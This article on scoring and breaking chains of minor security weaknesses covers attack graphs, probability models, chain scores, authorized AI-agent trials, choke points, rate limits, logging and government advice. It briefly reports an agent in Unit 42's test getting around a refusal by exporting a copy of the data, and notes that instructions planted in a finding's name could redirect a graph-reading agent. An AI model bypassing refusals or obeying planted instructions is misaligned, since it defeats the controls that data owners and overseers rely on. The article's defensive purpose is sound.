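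The counts also depend on how the analyst divides up the attack. At the hypothetical appointment service, the path has two steps if the analyst includes only the request and the download, but four if the analyst also includes learning the request's format and working out a document number. An outsider can learn the format from either the schema or the company's app, which makes two paths, though both rely on the same missing check.

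Larger networks have many more such variations. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) ran MulVAL on eight simulated networks with 199 machines in total and found 495,360 paths. If a repair removed 100,000 of them, the company still wouldn't know whether an attack had become much harder.

Steps can be weighted instead of counted equally. In ChainGraph, dos Santos gives each step a weight of 1, 3 or 6, with higher weights for steps defenders are more likely to notice, then searches for the path with the lowest total. In his example the total is 16, and a single easily noticed step contributes 6. The weighted total is more informative than a count of steps, but he chose the weights by hand.

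### The chance that a path succeeds

An analyst could instead estimate the chance of each step and multiply. Suppose anyone can open an account at the appointment service, and the analyst assumes these chances for the rest:

- 0.9 that the outsider works out the form of the request
- 0.8 that they work out somebody else's document number
- 0.7 that the document service returns a link to that file
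- 0.9 that the storage system delivers the file

The chance that the whole path succeeds is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.4536, or about 45%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole chain if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. Analysts rarely have such figures. They usually estimate each step separately, and multiplying those estimates assumes that success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next.

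A second route raises the total. If it has a 0.2 chance of success and is independent of the main one, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.4536) × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

This formula goes badly wrong when routes overlap. Suppose an attack graph contains ten variations of the main route, each with a 0.4536 chance, and all of them need the document service to return the link. Treating them as independent gives

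1 − (1 − 0.4536)^10 ≈ 0.998,

but the true figure can't exceed 0.7, because every variation fails if the document service refuses. With half a million overlapping paths, the formula would make almost any network look certain to fall.

The analyst should also write down what a figure like 0.7 means. It could mean that the request works on seven tries out of ten, in which case an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly get through. It could also mean that the analyst is 70% sure the check is missing. In that case, repeating the request doesn't help the attacker, because the check is either there or not.

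### Expected records lost

Multiplying the chance of success by the number of records gives the expected loss:

0.4536 × 2,000,000 ≈ 907,000 documents.

Singhal and Ou report that commercial attack-graph products calculated risk as the probability of an attack path multiplied by the loss at its end. This measure reflects the size of the data store, which CVSS leaves out. The number of records in the store is also usually easier to find out than the probability of the path.

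In this simple version the outsider takes either all two million documents or none, so the expected loss of 907,000 is an average weighted by probability, not a prediction of how many documents the outsider will take. A 1% chance of losing two million documents has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 20,000, but a company might survive losing 20,000 and not two million, so it should also look at the largest possible loss.

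The calculation can also include time. If the company noticed and stopped the copying after an hour, the outsider, copying 50 documents a second, would get at most 180,000. The expected loss would fall to about 82,000 documents, even though the chance of a breach would be the same. A measure of that chance alone would not reflect the benefit of fast detection.

### When one agent attempts every step

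One agent usually attempts every step in a chain, so its general ability affects its chances throughout. It would be fair to assume that the steps are independent if a different, randomly chosen attacker attempted each one. But a model that can interpret an unfamiliar schema can probably also recognise a numbering scheme, and one that loses track of its work may fail at several steps for the same reason.

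Suppose half of the agents that might attack never fail, while the other half have chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 of succeeding at the four steps. The average chance at each step is the same as before. The stronger agents always complete the path and the weaker ones complete it about 15% of the time, so the overall chance is about 58%, rather than the 45% found by multiplying the averages.

At one extreme, any agent able to do the hardest step can do the rest, so the path succeeds as often as its hardest step, 70% of the time. At the other, no attempt would ever fail at more than one step, so the failure rates add up to 0.7 and the path succeeds 30% of the time. It's hard to think of a reason why an agent's failures would never overlap, though.

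| Assumption | Chance of success | Expected documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 0.30 | 600,000 |
| Steps are independent | 0.45 | 907,000 |
| Independent steps, plus an independent second route | 0.56 | 1,126,000 |
| Half of the agents never fail | 0.58 | 1,154,000 |
| Steps rise and fall together | 0.70 | 1,400,000 |

The estimated chance of success on the main route ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 solely because of what the analyst assumes about dependence between the four steps. The chance assigned to each step stays the same. The upper part of the range seems more realistic for capable agents. The same dependence makes a second route less useful to the attacker than the formula suggests, because an agent that fails on the main route is more likely to fail on the second too.

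### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph can include these dependencies explicitly. Each point in the graph has a table giving its probability for every combination of the points that lead to it, which are its parents. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the matching entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

At the appointment service, the entry for "the outsider has a link" would be 0.7 if the outsider has a token, the form of the request and a document number, and zero otherwise. The graph contains that point only once, however many routes pass through it, so overlapping routes can't raise the total above 0.7. The analyst can also add a point for the agent's ability and connect it to every step, which would reproduce the 58% in the example of strong and weak agents.

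Singhal and Ou credit Frigault and colleagues with proposing to convert attack graphs into Bayesian networks. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a later version by Poolsappasit and colleagues that adds possible losses and repairs, so a company can estimate which repair gives the best return on its cost.

These graphs can also use evidence from an attack in progress. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) calls this dynamic analysis, in contrast to static analysis of a network at rest. If the appointment service's logs show that a patient's account has received a link to somebody else's file, the download is the only step left, and the chance of a loss rises from 0.45 to 0.9.

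The main weakness is that somebody has to supply many probabilities. A point with ten true-or-false parents needs a table of 2^10 = 1,024 entries, although simple AND and OR rules can fill in most of them. Longueira-Romero and colleagues note that analysts usually have to estimate these probabilities. Researchers often derive them from CVSS scores, which measure severity, not likelihood. If an analyst divided each fault's score by ten, the sequential numbering at the appointment service would get a probability of zero, and so would the whole path.

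Calculation is a smaller obstacle. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Lupu, 2016) reports that exact methods don't scale well, but that an approximate method gave acceptable accuracy on synthetic graphs with thousands of points. Accuracy here means agreement with the exact calculation, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities in the tables match how often attackers succeed.

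### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

All of these measures depend on known weaknesses. Wang and colleagues propose a measure for unknown ones, called k-zero-day safety. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has disclosed and fixed it. The measure k is the smallest number of different zero-day vulnerabilities that would let an attacker reach a particular target:

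k = the minimum, over all paths to the target, of the number of different unknown flaws on the path

In their example, a company has two machines behind a firewall, and neither has a known flaw. Outsiders can connect to a remote-login program on the outer machine. The inner machine, which is the target, runs the same program but accepts connections only from inside. One unknown flaw in that program would let an attacker take over the outer machine and then the inner one, so k is 1.

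If the company restricts who can connect to the login program on the outer machine, the attacker also needs a flaw in that restriction or in something else exposed, so k is 2. An ordinary scanner would report no difference between the two arrangements because neither contains a known flaw.

The measure doesn't require estimating how likely an unknown flaw is. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker is less likely to have two usable flaws than one, and that the probability of having k of them would fall exponentially with k if flaws occurred independently. Their ranking doesn't assume independence, but how safe a company should consider itself at k = 2 depends on that assumption. An agent that can find one unknown flaw may well be able to find another, so a given k should offer less protection as agents improve.

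k has a more basic limit for chains of misconfigurations. It is 0 for every system with an open path made of existing weaknesses, including the appointment service, because the outsider needs no unknown flaw. The measure becomes useful after the company has closed those paths and wants to know how much would have to go wrong before a new one opened.

Computing k exactly is also intractable for large networks. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method assumed a complete attack graph. Wang and colleagues offer faster approximate methods for the hard cases.

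### ChainGraph's severity score

Dos Santos's chain-severity score is meant to be much simpler to use. It starts with a finding's CVSS score and adds points for the path that the finding opens:

chain score = CVSS score + 2.0 if the path reaches the target + a weight for each step on the path

A high-risk step adds 0.6 to the total, a medium-risk step adds 0.3, and a low-risk step adds nothing. A total of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 or more is high, and 4.0 or more is medium. Dos Santos uses the shortest path to the target.

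On his one synthetic network, three findings with medium CVSS scores rose to 9.1, which is critical, when their paths were taken into account. Two of them had CVSS scores of 5.9 and 6.8.

Dos Santos describes the constants as "a policy choice", and the main result depends on them. If reaching the target added 1.8 points instead of 2.0, the three findings would score 8.9 and none would be critical. All five findings in his results were rated critical, so the severity bands wouldn't help a company decide which to fix first.

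Longer paths can also score higher, because each additional high-risk step raises a path's score by 0.6, even if that step would stop most attackers. A finding that started at 5.9 and was seven connections from the target ended up with the same score as one that started at 6.8 and was two connections away.

The appointment service is a useful second test. Suppose requesting someone else's document and downloading the file are high-risk steps, and every earlier step is low-risk.

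| Fault | CVSS score | Reaches the documents | Steps still ahead | Chain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public schema | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 8.5 (high) |
| No check on whose record the request is for | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 7.5 (high) |
| Storage that accepts any holder of a link | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 (medium) |
| Documents numbered in order | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 (below medium) |

The score moves the missing check from medium to high, so a company that fixes only high findings would now repair it and break the path. This improves on CVSS alone. But because the score still starts from the CVSS rating of each fault, the schema ranks first, even though taking it offline would achieve little. The four faults also get different scores for the same loss of two million documents, and the number of documents doesn't affect any of the scores.

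### Combining CVSS scores

Other methods combine the CVSS scores of several weaknesses into one score for a system. Longueira-Romero and colleagues sort these methods into three groups, based on whether they use simple arithmetic, attack graphs or Bayesian networks.

The arithmetic methods are easy to try on the appointment service, whose faults score 5.3, 0.0, 4.3 and 3.7. The highest score is 5.3 and the average is 3.3. A third method treats each score as a fraction of ten and combines them so that every addition counts for less:

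10 × [1 − (1 − 0.53) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.43) × (1 − 0.37)] ≈ 8.3

The same faults can therefore rate as low, medium or high severity depending on how their scores are combined. The 8.3 looks about right for this path, but only by luck, because the formula doesn't record whether one fault helps an attacker exploit another. Four faults with the same scores in four unconnected systems would also get 8.3. Longueira-Romero and colleagues warn that such methods can give many harmless flaws a severe combined score, or let one critical flaw dominate the score even when nobody can exploit it.

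Their own method is designed to avoid both errors. It adjusts each flaw's score for whether the flaw affects something the system uses, how deep in the system it lies, whether an attacker could reach it, and whether a public exploit exists. They tested it on OpenPLC, an open-source industrial controller with five known flaws. The method excluded two of the flaws, and the adjusted scores of the other three combine to about 7.8.

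The last part of the published formula then runs backwards. It divides 7.8 by the average of the original scores, 8.6, and subtracts the result from 10:

10 − 7.8 ÷ 8.6 ≈ 9.1

Longueira-Romero and colleagues report this 9.1 as the system's score. The formula subtracts less from 10 when an attacker could exploit less, so a system with nothing exploitable would score 10. Leaving out flaws an attacker can't reach is still a good idea, and 7.8 would have been the more sensible number to report.

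In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) compared 18 measures built from CVSS data with the time attackers needed for 34 successful attacks in an international defence exercise with more than 100 participants. They concluded that CVSS data alone didn't accurately reflect how long it took to break into a system.

The measures that used more of the data did better than those that used only the most severe flaw, which is evidence against the common habit of judging a system by its highest score. This result isn't evidence about paths between systems, though. The study also can't show which systems would have resisted attack, because all 34 attacks succeeded.

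### Scoring the asset at the end of the path

A company may care less about each finding than about the assets it wants to protect, such as a database, an account or a storage bucket. Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, score each asset from 0 to 1. Their team at Sola Security also produced the study of cloud severity ratings. The method calculates two kinds of exposure:

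Exposure from misconfigurations = 0.75 × [1 − (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × …]

Exposure from attack routes = 1 − e^(−p/τ)

Each w is a weight for the severity of one finding, p is the number of known attack routes to the asset, and τ sets how quickly the exposure rises with p. The score is the larger of the two exposures multiplied by a context factor, capped at 1. The context factor depends on how unusual the asset's settings are, how much else a compromise would affect, and how important the asset's function and data are. An AI model helps judge severity and importance, but fixed formulas produce the score.

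In their worked example, anyone can upload files to a bucket, and each new file automatically starts a program. The bucket has one high finding, weighted 0.45, and one critical finding, weighted 0.75, which together give an exposure of 0.647. Its one attack route gives an exposure of 0.811 with τ = 0.6. The context factor is 1.14, and the final score is 0.925, in the critical band.

The bucket's score also depends on the constants. Engelberg and colleagues use a standard τ of 7 in their evaluation. At that value, one attack route gives an exposure of only 0.13, so the misconfigurations would determine the bucket's score, which would fall to 0.74 (medium).

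A larger weakness is that the method works only if somebody has already found the attack path. The storage system at the appointment service has only one minor fault. With no known attack path, its exposure would be the minimum, 0.05, and even a context factor of 1.3 would raise its score only to about 0.07. Once somebody recorded the path, its score would rise to the maximum of 1 (again with τ = 0.6), although the service had not changed.

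Engelberg and colleagues applied the method to one organisation's 131,625 resources, of which only 8 had a recorded attack route. The scores don't show whether very few resources were open to attack or the system missed most of the routes.

### Measuring by trial

The company could also let an authorized agent attempt the path and record what happens. At the appointment service, testers could plant fake patient documents and count an attempt as successful if the agent retrieves one, with strict limits to keep it away from real records. For each attempt they would note the outcome, the cost, the time and the last step the agent completed. The average cost of one success is

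cost per attempt ÷ success rate,

so an agent that costs $60 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time costs $200 per success. A company can compare that with what its data would be worth to a thief.

Trials don't require assuming that the steps succeed independently, because the same agent attempts every step and the result includes any connection between its successes. They also replace guessed probabilities with observed ones. If the company's security team doesn't know when the trial will happen, the trial can also measure how long an attacker would go unnoticed.

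A successful attempt proves that the path exists and that this agent can follow it, but a failure is much harder to interpret. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, which is high enough for an attacker who can make many attempts.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a path is open, and knows from other tests that the agent completes an open path of this kind 60% of the time. After one failed attempt, the chance that the path is open falls to 29%, and after five it falls to about 1%. But this calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the agent lacks the skill for one of the steps, it will fail every time whether the path is open or not, so five failures are hardly more informative than one.

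Testers should therefore plant a known path of similar difficulty and confirm that the agent can complete it. They should also look at how the agent failed, because a refusal from the document service is evidence that the check works, while an agent that ran out of money studying the login page never tested it.

The software around the model also affects the result. Dos Santos cites his earlier benchmark, in which models used directly covered 21% to 54% of the attack paths in a test network, compared with 96% to 100% when purpose-built software organised their work. A company that tested itself with an unaided model could miss half of its open attack paths and conclude that it was safe.

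Failed trials also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra beat the AISI network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to beat, although nobody had weakened the network. The company should always record the model, its tools and its budget alongside a failed result. It should repeat the trial when a much stronger model comes out and when the company's own systems change. A successful trial stays relevant until somebody closes the path it found, and later models will probably make that path easier to follow.

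### Whether any measure predicts breaches

If a measure of chaining risk works, the environments it ranks as most dangerous should later suffer more breaches than the others. There is no published evidence that any of the measures described here passes that test on real organisations. Engelberg and colleagues say they had no record of incidents, so they could check only that their formulas behaved as designed. EPSS predicts the exploitation of individual flaws, not breaches of particular companies.

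Sommestad and Sandström's work with MulVAL comes closest to such a test. In November 2012, two teams of Swedish security specialists spent 48 hours attacking the 199 simulated machines, using publicly available tools. Scripts simulated office workers who opened every attachment and clicked every link. Sommestad and Sandström then compared the results with MulVAL's predictions of which machines an outsider could fully control.

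| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to take over | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible to take over | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had predicted to be safe as one it had not. They took over 34 machines that were supposed to be safe, each time by exploiting a flaw that the vulnerability scanner had missed. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL's predictions became correct for only 7 of the 34. The predictions for the other 27 were still wrong because MulVAL's rules give a remote attacker only an ordinary user's rights, whereas these attacks gave full control.

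With both errors corrected, the graph included all 40 successful attacks. But when Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access as a takeover, the corrected analysis also marked the vast majority of uncompromised machines as vulnerable. Marking nearly every machine means missing few breaches, but it doesn't help a company decide what to fix.

The 74 machines that MulVAL predicted could be compromised but were not are weaker evidence against it. The teams had only two days and rarely tried a reliable attack on one of the paths MulVAL had predicted, so some of those machines might have been compromised in a longer exercise. The networks also contained unusually old software, and the predictions concerned known software flaws more than the misconfigurations discussed here. Sommestad and Sandström recommend caution and further tests. They see little reason to doubt the logic of attack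 graphs when the input is correct, so the result is mainly a warning about incomplete scans and wrong assumptions about what each weakness gives an attacker. These errors can affect every measure that starts from an attack graph.

A proper test would score many organisations on the same day and compare the scores with their breaches over the following year. If 2% of companies suffered a serious breach in a year, a study of 1,000 would have only 20 to learn from, and some victims would never notice or report theirs. Companies that saw their scores would also fix the worst attack paths, which could make an accurate measure look wrong. By the end of the year, attackers would be using more capable agents than the scores were designed for.

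## How to break chains

A company that knows which chains lead to its data can choose repairs based on which chains they break. It doesn't have to fix every fault in a chain, and the best one to fix first may not be the one with the highest severity score.

### Choke points and minimum cuts

A choke point is a link that many chains pass through, so one repair there breaks all of them. A minimum cut is the set of repairs that breaks every known chain to the target with the least total effort. If all repairs take equal effort, it is the smallest such set.

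The busiest choke point isn't always part of the minimum cut. Suppose six chains lead to a customer database:

| Chains | Links they use |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Shared server, backup account |
| 3 and 4 | Shared server, old login page |
| 5 | Backup account |
| 6 | Old login page |

Fixing the backup account and the old login page breaks all six chains, so those two repairs are the minimum cut. The shared server appears in four chains, more than any other link, but a company that fixes it still needs two more repairs to break chains 5 and 6.

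A program could find the minimum cut by trying every combination of repairs, but 40 possible repairs give 2^40 combinations, over a trillion. Much faster exact methods exist for graphs in which each step has only one precondition. The problem is harder when steps have several preconditions that must all be met. A common shortcut is to fix the link that breaks the most chains, remove those chains and repeat. In this example, the shortcut starts with the shared server and ends with three repairs, when two would be enough.

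A company can easily check a proposed cut by deleting the links in the cut from its attack graph and searching again. If the search still reaches the data, the company needs another repair.

### Four repairs at the appointment service

The hypothetical appointment service has four faults, and three of them are minimum cuts by themselves, at least for the one path described earlier.

| Repair | Effect on the path | What could still expose documents |
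|---|---|---|
| Take the schema offline | Delays the start | The company's app, which uses the same requests |
| Give documents random identifiers | Ends it, if the old numbers stop working | A leaked list of identifiers |
| Check whose record each request is for | Ends it | An older service without the check |
| Make storage check who may read each file | Ends it | Copies of the files kept elsewhere |

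Taking the schema offline only slows the outsider. They might spend a day studying the app, but the copying would still take 11 hours.

Random identifiers break the chain only if the company replaces the old ones. A developer might give random identifiers to new documents but keep the old numbers valid so that existing bookmarks still work. All two million existing documents would then be as easy to list as before.

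To close this path, the storage system itself has to check the person requesting the file. Two common fixes would also fail here. Making links expire after five minutes wouldn't stop a program that downloads each file within seconds of receiving its link. If the company instead made the storage private and had the document service fetch the files, the service would still give them to strangers because it wouldn't check whose they were.

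If a forgotten older version of the document service is still online, adding the check to the current version is not enough. Both versions get their files from the same storage, so a check at that choke point would stop both routes. That check is harder to build, because a storage system usually records files and permissions, not which patient a letter concerns.

The company should start with object-level authorization in the document service, which protects the documents even if their identifiers leak. It should then find and shut down older versions of the service. A check in storage is a good second barrier, particularly if a different team builds it, because one team could make the same mistake twice.

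### Choke points in ChainGraph

Dos Santos's ChainGraph example uses graph software to look for choke points in a synthetic company network. One attacker there captures and cracks an employee's password, then uses it to obtain a login certificate in an administrator's name, logs in with the certificate, and copies the network's stored password data.

The software ranked each point by betweenness centrality, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other points pass through it. Logging in with the certificate scored 54.5 and copying the password data scored 50.0, while capturing the first password scored 16.0. Dos Santos recommends tightening the rules for issuing certificates and restricting who may copy the password data. Preventing the first capture would take little effort, but it would leave other routes open, including one that starts with the certificate fault.

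That advice is sensible, but betweenness doesn't identify a minimum cut. In a straight chain of seven points, the betweenness scores would be 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0. The middle point scores highest, although removing any other point would break the chain just as well. Some differences in dos Santos's ranking may therefore reflect only each step's position in the chain. The ranking also leaves out the cost of each repair, and it comes from the same hand-written graph as his severity scores.

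Dos Santos suggests fixing the highest-ranked point, rerunning the analysis and repeating. Someone has to rebuild the software's copy of the graph after every change, or the software will keep ranking links that no longer exist.

### Controls for the links nobody found

No attack graph contains every link, so a company also needs controls that limit the damage when an attacker uses one it missed.

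An account-wide block on public storage is one of the simplest ways to break a chain. If an employee later makes a bucket public by mistake, the block overrides that setting. The block would help the appointment service only if its links work because the files are public. It would not stop a link that itself grants access to a private file.

An intruder can do less with a stolen token if it expires quickly and grants few permissions. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised companies that run AI agents to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC also recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials. It suggests that companies could keep credentials away from the agent and have a separate program, a proxy, add them to the agent's requests. An intruder who took over the agent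 could still send requests through the proxy, but couldn't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

These measures would do little against the outsider at the appointment service, who can log in again whenever a token expires. Limiting how many documents each account can open would be more effective.

### Limits on reading and copying

At 50 documents a second, the outsider can copy all two million in about 11 hours. If the company limits each account to one document a second, copying them takes 23 days. But an outsider with 50 accounts could still finish in 11 hours.

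One document a second is also far more than any patient needs. Suppose the company allows each patient account 100 documents a day. The time needed is then

days = documents ÷ (accounts × daily limit).

With one account, the outsider would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years. With 1,000 accounts they would need 20 days, and with 20,000 they would need only one. The limit is therefore only as strong as the checks on opening an account, such as asking each new patient for a code from their clinic.

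Counting requests by internet address is weaker still, because an attacker can switch addresses without opening new accounts, as Optus says its attacker did.

The company can also count the documents leaving the whole service, across all accounts. Suppose patients and clinics normally open 40,000 a day. Copying everything in 11 hours would raise that day's total to 51 times normal, and copying one document a second would roughly triple it. An outsider adding no more than 10% to normal traffic could take only 4,000 documents a day and would need 500 days to copy everything.

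This count should set off an alarm rather than shut the service down automatically. Otherwise, anyone able to generate enough traffic could lock every clinic out of its records.

Fake documents provide an alarm that doesn't depend on volume. Suppose the company scatters 2,000 among the two million real ones, so that about one in 1,000 is fake. No patient has a reason to open one. After an outsider has copied 3,000 documents, the chance that they have opened at least one fake is

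1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%.

Requesting 3,000 documents takes one minute at 50 a second and 50 minutes at one a second. Spreading the requests over thousands of accounts makes no difference. However, the company has to keep the fake documents out of its statistics and out of real patients' search results.

### Joining the logs

Each request in the outsider's path looks ordinary in the log of the system that receives it. The registration log shows one new account among hundreds that day. The document service logs a valid token and a successful reply. The storage system logs the use of a genuine link but not who used it, because it doesn't require a token.

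The company has to join these logs by identity to see the path. The document service could record which account received each link, so an analyst can match every download to an account. The joined record would show that an account opened that morning had received documents belonging to 3,000 patients.

The number of different patients is a better signal than the number of documents. A patient with a long illness may open 200 letters in an evening, but they should all concern that patient or a member of the family. An alarm on this number makes almost the same comparison as the missing object-level check, but a company should add both because the alarm can reveal that a check has failed or that an old service never had one.

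Joining records by identity fails when the attacker changes identity partway through, for example by stealing an administrator's token. The company then also needs to join records by the data accessed. In Unit 42's test, an agent got around a refusal by exporting a copy of the data. A refused read followed minutes later by an export of the same dataset deserves an alert, even if a different account requested the export.

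AI agents may currently be easier to notice than careful human intruders. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers agents' attacks easy to detect because the agents search exhaustively. The agency warns that this may change if the makers of attack tools start to prioritise stealth.

### How long detection takes

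Dwell time is the period between an intruder getting in and somebody detecting the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was nine days when the victim's own staff detected the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to a summary on longform.social.

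IBM's annual study found much longer times, with an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's article *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the total rose to 247 days, the first increase after five years of improvement, and breaches of data stored in several places took 256 days.

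The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. A few breaches that stay hidden for years raise IBM's average but barely affect Mandiant's median. Mandiant's cases also include ransomware, where criminals often reveal themselves by demanding money.

On any of these figures, an outsider who needs 11 hours would finish long before a typical victim noticed. The result for the 23-day copy depends on who detects it, if the copying starts on the first day:

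| Time to detection | Documents copied at one a second | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 778,000 | 39% |
| 14 days | 1,210,000 | 60% |
| 25 days | 2,000,000 | 100% |

How much a rate limit helps therefore depends on how quickly the company can detect and stop the copying. If that took 14 days, the company would have to limit the outsider to about 714 documents a day, or one every two minutes, to lose no more than 10,000. If it took an hour, the company could allow almost three documents a second and stay within the same total.

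### What governments advise

Government advice now treats chains of minor weaknesses as a problem for senior management. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published guidance for company boards (ASD, 2026). It suggests that boards ask where minor weaknesses "could be combined into a major cyber security incident" and whether the company is delaying repairs "due to a perceived low exposure or severity".

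These are good questions, but the guidance doesn't give a method for answering them. In its list of practical actions, repair deadlines still depend on severity and exposure. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), starts with high and critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems. That is a reasonable first step in an emergency, but it would leave all four faults at the appointment service in place.

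ASD's more specific recommendations would break several of the chains described earlier. It tells companies to remove unused accounts regularly, which would have closed the forgotten test account at McHire. It also recommends searching code, settings files and shared folders for unprotected passwords and keys.

The NCSC judged in November that companies could prevent nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen by following established good practice. Martin quotes its warning that "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" can now be found in minutes, after going unnoticed for years. Those attacks mostly used ordinary weaknesses, so the NCSC's conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to the strongest models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December, after two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest test network, the NCSC urged companies to reduce what they expose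 to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

The same result weakens ASD's (2026) conclusion, from May, that existing defences still slowed AI attacks effectively. ASD had noted that Claude Mythos Preview often failed when a network had separate sections, but AISI's harder network also had them, and they didn't stop GPT-6 Astra. ASD's advice to design systems on the assumption that an intruder will get in still makes sense, because the successful runs took long enough for an alert security team to step in.

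### A policy for minor findings

A company can't investigate thousands of minor findings one at a time, so it should first look for settings that produce many of them. In Goldberg and Engelberg's study, each rule produced about 165 findings on average. Many findings from one rule come from the same template or default setting, though they don't always share a cause.

Good defaults keep new storage private and make every new endpoint refuse requests until a developer specifies who may use it. They help most when the product's maker sets them. Mage AI's new default login, for example, protects customers who never read the security instructions. Microsoft ships AutoGen Studio, a tool for building groups of AI agents, without a login by default, so each customer has to add one before putting it online.

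A new default doesn't fix existing systems, and employees can switch it off. ASD therefore advises companies to record an approved set of settings, apply it everywhere and automatically detect any system that no longer matches it. Updates won't fix most of these misconfigurations. WA SOC's *Baseline for Vulnerability Management*, a Western Australian government guide that summarises the NCSC's principles, calls for a separate process to triage those that remain after an update.

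The company should next re-examine accepted risks, meaning findings that someone decided not to fix. It can start with those one or two steps from its most sensitive data in the attack graph, then work backwards. Each accepted risk should have an owner, a review date and a note of the assumption behind it. At the hypothetical clinic, the note on the missing check might read "only real patients can log in". The forgotten test page makes that assumption false, so anyone who found the page would know to reconsider the decision not to add the check.

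Stephens argues that software can score and test findings at this scale, but people who understand the organisation should decide which data matters most and which risks to accept. He also recommends giving findings lower priority when a test shows that nobody can exploit them in the company's own environment. This saves time, but the results go out of date as quickly as those of any other failed test.

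The company can have an authorized agent try to connect findings near sensitive data. If the agent finds a path to the data, one person should be responsible for breaking it, even if its links belong to different teams. Otherwise each team may leave the repair to the others.

Such tests don't require the best models. ASD (2026) says widely available AI tools can achieve strong results with well-designed software around them. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC recommends starting with systems that outsiders can reach, where most of the chains described here began.

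### Cost and false alarms

Running the agents probably costs less than paying staff to set up the tests, review the results and make the repairs. If a company tested 20 systems every month at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's network, it would spend about $40,000 a year on the runs. SecureWorld gives the average cost of a breach as $4.99 million, so the runs would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a breach by about 0.8 percentage points. The reduction would have to be larger to cover staff costs too, and larger for a small company, which would lose less in a breach.

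False alarms take up staff time too. If the appointment service has 300,000 active patients and each day one in 10,000 has a good reason to exceed the daily limit, it gets 30 false alarms a day. Receptionists and auditors open many patients' documents as part of their jobs, so they need different limits. Combining signals helps because an account that opens many documents from many unrelated patients is much more suspicious than one that only opens many documents.

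Agents can also report attack paths that don't work. Digital Watch says the NCSC recommends that both AI and humans verify the results. Having the agent retrieve one of the fake documents would prove that a path works.

### Testing live systems

An agent testing a live system could delete data, lock out users or send real messages. At the airline that Wiz tested, a careless agent could have cancelled passengers' flights. Testing a copy of the system avoids these risks, but a copy probably lacks the forgotten servers and old accounts that make the live system vulnerable.

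A company could test dangerous actions only on a copy of its system and give the agent read-only access to the live one. After the Hugging Face breach, ASD (2026) recommended starting with lower-risk uses, keeping permissions to a minimum, logging what agents do and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The NCSC wants companies to be able to "pull the plug" quickly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Network rules and account permissions should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or misread a written instruction.

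NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One reason for this view may be that attackers don't have to keep the target's service running, so they can be less careful.

The testing agent can also become a link in a chain. ASD (2026) warns that badly governed defensive AI can create new attack paths, for instance if it has excessive access or relies on untrusted input. The company should include the agent's account in its attack graph and disable it between tests.

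### Stolen attack maps

An attack graph would give a thief a list of working routes to the company's data. Dos Santos reduces this risk by keeping raw evidence out of the graph, which stores only a digital fingerprint and a pointer to a separate file. His database accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The agent can read the graph freely but needs approval to change it. He also warns that an attacker could plant instructions for the agent in a finding's name, so the agent should treat everything in the graph as data rather than instructions.

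If a company uses a model hosted by another firm, it sends parts of the map outside its own systems. The NCSC advises checking what the model can access, how long the host keeps the data, and which country's laws apply.

An intruder with a capable agent can search for attack paths even if the company never maps them. But the search takes time and creates traffic that defenders may notice, and a stolen map would let the intruder skip much of it. The company should set the tightest access limits on the map's details of paths that are still waiting for repairs, and delete the details of old paths once it has confirmed that they are closed.
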